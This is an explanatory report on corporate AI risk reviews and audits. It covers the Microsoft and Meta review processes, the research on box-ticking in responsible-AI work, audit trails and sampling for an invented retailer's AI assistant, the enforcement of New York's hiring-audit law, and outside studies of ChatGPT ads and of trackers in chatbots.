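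Reviewers of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a user's work account, identified risks such as prompt injection. The product asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft offered it to an early-access group in March 2026 and released it generally in June. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions. Microsoft first released it in May, only to selected adults in the United States, the group the team had studied in its user research.

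These cases suggest that projects go through review early enough to affect their design, although Microsoft chose which cases to describe. It is harder to tell how often reviewers refuse, because Microsoft's figures for Sensitive Use reviews count submissions. The total of 450 cases doesn't show how many were refused or changed. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported an earlier claim by the company that it had declined to build and deploy some applications. In OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk it finds under its framework for the most advanced models.

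### Automated review at Meta

Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents. Until recently, they wrote, human evaluators had carried out almost all of the company's privacy and integrity reviews, which checked, for example, whether a new feature on Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook could harm minors or spread misleading content.

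TipRanks's summary of NPR's report says that, under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach users. The Public's Radio, which carried the NPR report, says that people would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. The product team would decide whether to ask for a manual review.

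Meta said the change would streamline decisions. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* adds that products in the EU would keep a separate process. It also quotes Meta as saying that language models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas.

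Critics doubt that the automated decisions are all low-risk. The documents list AI safety and risks to young people among the areas covered. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, another copy of the report, includes critical algorithm updates and new safety features among the changes. One critic quoted in the report pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. EPIC, a US privacy group, argues that assessing risk requires knowledge of several disciplines and of how, where and by whom a product will be used, and that AI cannot assess these accurately.

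Meta's basic reasoning is sound, because automating routine reviews can free experts for difficult ones. Automated checks can also do better than tired people, as in the Claude Code experiment. But judging whether a new feature could harm teenagers is less well defined than recognising a command that deletes a database. The documents describe a plan, so they can't show whether the new system misses more risks than the old one did.

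Both companies rely on product teams to describe their own projects, and those teams usually want to launch. A team that wrongly answers "no" to the question about minors, through dishonesty or carelessness, may get a lighter review. The retailer has the same problem with its short questionnaire for small changes. If it makes 50 small changes a month, the team describes 5 of them wrongly, and someone rechecks 5 of the 50 at random, the recheck has a 42% chance of finding at least one error each month and an 81% chance over three months. Rechecking every change that affects prices or refunds would make the most harmful mistakes easier to catch.

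### Why reviews turn into form-filling

Research on these routines is better at explaining how they fail than at measuring whether they prevent harm. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. Most used interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Early studies found that a few motivated employees improvised most of the work and that teams rarely used checklists. Since about 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated staff and established procedures.

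More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Review staff still often have to work to product teams' schedules, which leaves them time for only a superficial evaluation. Many fear that their work is becoming a box-ticking exercise. Start-ups find it especially hard to make time for such work.

Unclear authority also weakens reviews. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in related jobs. About 77% of those surveyed said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like. Some of the managers interviewed assumed that another team had dealt with the matter, and one trusted that colleagues had "already approved this". A form with five signatures can encourage the same assumption, so the retailer's form gives the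 decision to one person.

In the survey, people whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. If 3% of people without a policy did such testing, that would correspond to about 30% of people with one, making them ten times as likely to do it, not 14 times. The survey cannot show that the policies caused the testing, because careful companies may do both. Leadership commitment had a smaller but consistent link with all eight practices in the survey.

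Incentives can work against a review even when everyone understands it. One manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions were closely tied to shipping products. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which motivates people to keep documenting well. A retailer that copies this should also reward people for finding and fixing problems, or its documentation may improve without any change to the product.

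*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a review process became a formality at one technology organisation. During about 22 hours of observation in 2023, the researchers saw a data scientist skip a template's sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its risk templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. The organisation already provided templates, training and personal coaching, so more of the same would probably not have helped.

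To make the risks feel more real, the researchers then used a language model to write short stories about severe and unexpected harm from each participant's own system. In one example, maintenance software neglects a rarely used lift, which traps the disabled employee who depends on it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who saw such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The test measured attention in a single session, not whether anyone later built a safer product. But the idea takes little effort to try, and the retailer could open each release review by reading out one real conversation that went wrong.

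People also take a requirement more seriously if it helps them do their jobs. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) describe a 90-minute workshop in which eight members of an AI start-up's development team discussed 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. The team welcomed logging because it would help them trace errors that customers reported. But the developers said technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance, and rated formal risk management as a lot of work for little effect.

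The company turned the agreed actions into tickets in its normal project software, so they appeared alongside the developers' other work. Even so, seven of the eight participants said that governance competed with product improvements for time. The study covered one small company, and participants may have been polite about the exercise because one of the researchers was also the company's AI governance officer.

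The retailer can use the same idea to improve its release form. The entry on stopping the assistant helps the engineer on call at night, and the testers' entry gives the product team faults to fix. If nobody can say who uses an entry, the retailer should remove it. Some entries mainly serve auditors or regulators, and the team is more likely to complete those carefully if it knows what these readers will check.

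To check whether the form has become a formality, the head of support could look through the last ten for entries copied word for word from the previous release, signatures dated after the release, and "none" under testers' doubts every time. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, but if eight of the ten forms have the same text under "worst plausible harm", the team has probably stopped thinking about the question.

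## Auditing whether the practices work

The retailer can tell from copied text in a release form that a team has stopped thinking. Even a carefully completed form doesn't show that customers are better off, so the retailer also needs an audit, in which someone who did not do the work compares the evidence with criteria chosen beforehand.

### Existence, use and effect

For every practice, the auditor should ask whether it exists, whether people and software follow it, and whether it has the intended effect. A company can truthfully answer yes to the first two questions and still fail its customers. Cigna's doctors signed the claim refusals as the process required, but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

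The evidence for one oversight control, one notice and one limit on personalisation might look like this:

| Question | Approval of refused refunds above 200 euros | Notice that the assistant is AI | Ban on notes about money worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | A written rule, named reviewers and a setting that holds each refusal until someone approves it | Agreed wording, and the code that displays or speaks it | A row in the register of permitted uses, and a filter in the memory store |
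| Do people and software follow it? | Every refusal in the message log has an earlier approval | Recordings of randomly chosen conversations show the notice before the first answer | A random sample of stored notes contains none, and attempts to save one fail |
| Does it have the intended effect? | Reviewers stop most seeded errors | Customers know afterwards that they dealt with AI | Test customers get the same offers whether or not they have mentioned losing a job |

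In the retailer's own figures, reviewers stopped only 30% of the seeded errors in which the assistant had misapplied the returns rule, even though an employee may have approved every large refused refund. Skipped approvals and missed errors need different fixes. If reviewers skip approvals, their manager has to find out why, but enforcing the same routine more strictly won't help if they approve every case and miss the errors.

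Effects are the hardest to establish because they require a comparison. If complaints about vouchers fall after the retailer bans notes about money worries, the cause might be the ban or lower kettle sales that month. The paired test conversations in the table avoid this problem because the two customers differ only in what they said about their job.

### The audit trail

An auditor can only examine decisions that left a record. For each one, the retailer should keep eight pieces of information. The record below is for the coffee machine whose 240-euro refund the retailer refused:

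| Field | Example entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Assistant 3.3, supplier's model number, instructions of 14 October | Whether a fault began with a particular release |
| Input | Customer's message, order dates, returns policy; no memory notes | Whether the assistant had a wrong fact, or one it should not have used |
| Output | "Refuse 240 euros: return requested after 48 days" | What the assistant proposed before anyone changed it |
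| Reviewer | Employee R-07 | Whether this person had the training and authority |
| Time spent | 50 seconds | Whether the reviewer had time to look |
| Decision | Approved | How often reviewers agree with the assistant |
| Reason | "Delivered 2 September, return requested 20 October" | Whether the reason fits the facts |
| Later outcome | Customer reported a faulty pump on 3 November; refund paid on 9 November | Whether the decision was right |

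The decision would look sound without the last entry, which gives the auditor reason to ask whether the reviewer should have checked for a fault and how many other customers received the same answer. The complaints system has to add the outcome weeks later, so both systems need to use the same case number.

When recording the input, the retailer should save the memory notes exactly as the assistant read them, because a customer may later correct or delete a note. The time entry should count only the minutes in which the reviewer was active. Otherwise, a case left open during a break will appear to have been reviewed thoroughly.

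Without good records, it is difficult to reconstruct later how an AI product reached its results. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the claims that AI agents make and the sources behind them, gives the example of hiring software. If the software keeps no record for each candidate, an auditor has to piece together the scores from its logs.

To test whether the trail is complete, the auditor can pick 50 refunds from the payment system and look for the recorded decision behind each. The auditor can also pick 50 refund decisions from the trail and look for the matching payments, to find refunds that never reached the customer. Engineers who can change the assistant should not be able to edit the trail. The trail also contains private conversations, so the retailer should restrict who can read it and delete each entry once nobody can still contest the decision.

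### An audit from scope to retest

Suppose the retailer wants to audit its AI notice. The auditor first sets the scope, which covers the notice in chat, by phone and in emails, from October to December 2026, in versions 3.2 and 3.3. The scope should also define a failure, for example any conversation in which the assistant answers a question before giving the notice. If the auditor defines failure only after seeing the results, the product team may argue that a notice hidden behind a cookie banner still counts.

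Next, the auditor needs permission to read logs and settings, use a test copy of the assistant and talk to staff without their manager present. If the team refuses any of this, the final report should say so, because readers will otherwise assume the auditor saw everything.

The auditor, not the support team, should then draw the sample from a complete list of conversations. If 300 randomly chosen conversations all contain the notice, the true failure rate is probably below 1% by the 3/n rule. This estimate applies only to the kinds of conversation sampled, so it doesn't cover the retailer's emails to courier firms, which were not on the list.

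The sample may also include too few conversations of one kind to support a 1% bound for that kind. If 285 of the 300 conversations were chats and 15 were phone calls, the upper bound for calls alone is about 18%. At 500 calls a day, up to 90 callers might not hear the notice. To support the 1% bound for each channel, the auditor needs 300 chats and 300 calls.

Auditors should test the product as well as check its records, because a log entry such as "notice sent" doesn't prove that the customer could see the notice. They can open the chat on an old phone, use a screen reader, interrupt the telephone greeting, and move from the assistant to an employee and back. A test of the ban on notes about money worries would include indirect remarks such as "it's been a rough spring".

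Suppose the auditor listens to 300 calls and finds 6 without the notice, all after an employee had transferred the caller back to the assistant. That is 2% of the sample, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or between 4 and 22 calls a day. The written finding should give these numbers, the cause and the rule the retailer broke, because the board couldn't judge the problem from "Minor issue with phone notices".

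An engineer fixes the transfer software by an agreed date. The retailer also checks whether any affected callers accepted less than it owed them, since the fix won't help them.

The retest has to use enough new calls. If the fix had no effect and 2% of calls still lacked the notice, a retest of 30 calls would find no failures 55% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time for 300 calls. If all the failures follow transfers, the auditor can learn more from fewer calls by testing only transferred calls.

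### Internal audits, certificates and standards

Companies can use several kinds of formal audit, and a good result means something different in each:

| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whatever the company puts in the scope | Measured if the scope includes them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How the company manages AI: policies, roles, risk assessments, internal checks | The company sets its own measures |
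| Digital Services Act audit | Whether a very large platform meets its legal duties | Partly, through the duty to reduce certain risks |
| Assessment against EN 18286:2026 | Quality management at a provider of high-risk AI | Mainly indirect |

Internal auditors know the product and can get access quickly, but they need to be independent of the people they examine. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should separate four responsibilities: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing it, and providing assurance. At the retailer, the head of support could own the risk of wrong refusals, and an internal auditor could provide assurance. Ines Moreau, who decides on releases, could not audit the release reviews, because she would be judging her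 own decisions.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an outside body found a working management system at the supplier. But the standard sets no minimum catch rate for reviewers and no maximum number of missing notices. A buyer should also read the scope on the certificate, which may cover a different product or only one office.

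According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo audits "for compliance" with its rules. These rules include assessing and reducing risks such as harm to minors, so an auditor has to consider whether the platform's measures work. This makes the audit closer to an audit of effects than to a management certificate. A platform could still comply with the Act while its advertising software treats some customers worse in a way that none of its duties cover. The invented retailer is too small for this requirement to apply.

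The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which turn its general duties into technical requirements. If a provider meets such a standard, authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The first is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk systems. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the standard's reference had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). At that point, no harmonised standard covered human oversight or transparency.

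Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses the European standard alongside ISO/IEC 42001. The two are easy to confuse because both concern how an organisation manages its work, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

Committees are still writing other standards, and outsiders find it hard to follow the process. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. The standards will strongly influence what companies have to prove, so it matters who writes them and whose objections the committees reject.

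### New York City's hiring law

The main test of mandatory AI audits so far is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

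A few months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call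 "null compliance".

The published results also looked surprisingly good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer has a reason to withhold an audit, because a bad ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

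The New York State Comptroller later examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. City staff failed to route 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the responsible department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

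The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none. It is still strong evidence that the city's reviewers missed problems, because both teams looked at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question. Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement, but its account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points. The city department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody had reported, citing limited resources.

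The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because the department relied mainly on complaints and most of the test complaints never reached it. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it can but rarely does.

After two years, there was evidence about whether employers had published audits, but almost none about whether they treated applicants more fairly. The city may learn more from New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how such tools affect employees. Other lawmakers could avoid some of the problems by requiring every employer that uses a hiring tool, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a short statement in a public register. Outsiders could then distinguish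 a claimed exemption from a missing audit.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which companies and their outside auditors reported fabricated data. The Digital Services Act goes further than Local Law 144 by prohibiting fees that depend on the result and limiting what else the auditor may sell to the platform, but the platform still pays the auditor.

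The retailer can't remove this conflict, but it can reduce it. Its board could choose the auditor, agree a fixed fee and change firms every few years. The firm that audits the safeguards should not also design them. The auditor should send the full report directly to the board, so that the head of support can respond to the findings but not soften them first.

Like payment, auditors' discretion can weaken an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

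More detailed criteria would help. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have also published audits under the New York law, requires a company to show that it has proper governance and a risk assessment before the auditor examines the impact ratios. Even correctly calculated ratios can mean little if nobody has considered how the employer uses the score.

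Auditors may also lack access to the product's inner workings. Most employers in New York rent their hiring tools, so neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's training data. The retailer has the same problem with the language model it buys. Its contract should require the supplier to announce changes to the model and provide a fixed version for testing. If the supplier refuses further access, an auditor can still measure how the finished assistant treats customers, but may not be able to explain why it treats them that way.

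### Who sees ads on ChatGPT

People with no access can still measure some effects. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses who sees ads on the free and low-cost versions. The underlying study, released in August, was a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers create simulated users and compare what each one receives.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which researchers set up 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic compositions. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or nearly three ads per 100 conversations.

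Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income, so a $50,000 difference multiplies the odds by 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If an account from a $40,000 neighbourhood saw ads in 4% of conversations, one from a $90,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.5%. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

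The study can't show why income mattered. OpenAI uses a person's general location to choose ads, so advertisers might have been more interested in some areas. The simulated users may also have had different kinds of conversations. Although there were 127,000 conversations, the comparison between incomes depends on only 91 accounts. OpenAI could investigate the pattern much more reliably with its own delivery records.

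The study is also a partial check on OpenAI's promises. The researchers found that ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as the company says. OpenAI also promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads would not appear near subjects such as health or politics during its test. Outsiders can check this by asking about those subjects from many accounts and recording any ads.

OpenAI's promise that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, is harder to check from a user's account. Researchers could buy an ad and see what information they receive, but this would show only what one advertiser gets. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which researchers ran ads for real jobs on Facebook to look for discrimination.

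### Trackers in nine chatbots

Outsiders can also record what a website or app sends to other companies. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) did this for nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. All nine included at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the researchers identified 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on material from conversations, such as titles, links, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that could connect it to a particular user.

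In *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, Rijo (2026) describes tests that researchers ran from Spain in May 2026. They asked the chatbots health questions using guest, free and paid accounts, and either ignored the cookie banner, refused optional cookies or accepted all cookies. Refusing optional cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active.

The 80.8% figure probably means that 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services the researchers found on the websites remained active. One of the 26 is a tool that manages cookie choices, which may have to run to record a refusal. The figure shows that outside companies may still receive data after a user clicks "reject", but not that 80.8% of advertising continued or that the chatbots kept sending 80.8% of the conversation data. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a review at EU level.

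Critics had already questioned what such data flows prove. IMDEA's first results, published in May, covered only four services. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner objected that the researchers had no evidence that trackers read conversations, and that a link exposes the text only if others can open the page. The objection is fair for some of the findings, but it matters less where a service sends the prompt itself.

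Other studies found a similar problem. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company, and that three sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what people do on a page. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) covers 42 platforms, 17 of them built for specific tasks, and traces each leak of conversation data to the user action that triggered it.

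None of these methods shows what happens to data after they reach a company's servers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) describes a cookie that appears designed to connect activity on advertisers' websites with ChatGPT accounts. The investigators saw the data leave the browser, but they could not observe any matching, which would take place on OpenAI's servers.

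The retailer can run a small version of these tests before every release. A tester refuses optional cookies and types an unusual made-up sentence into the chat. The tester then searches the browser's outgoing traffic for that sentence, the conversation title and the test customer's email address. If any of them goes to an advertising company, the retailer has broken its own rule. The tester should repeat this in the app and after accepting cookies, because different services may be active in each case.

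Simulated customers have limits as well. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of ads shown to minors on TikTok, covered only four topics in one location over ten days, partly because the accounts needed constant supervision and the platform might ban them. Platforms may also treat new accounts differently from those with years of history. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses language models to operate the accounts, with characters based on survey data. It compares each character with itself under different conditions, so that quirks in the model's behaviour should largely cancel out.

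Researchers who create test accounts may also break anti-fraud laws or a company's terms. The retailer could reduce that risk by giving them written permission, provided they avoid real customers' data and report serious faults before publishing them. It should not require them to get its approval for what they publish.
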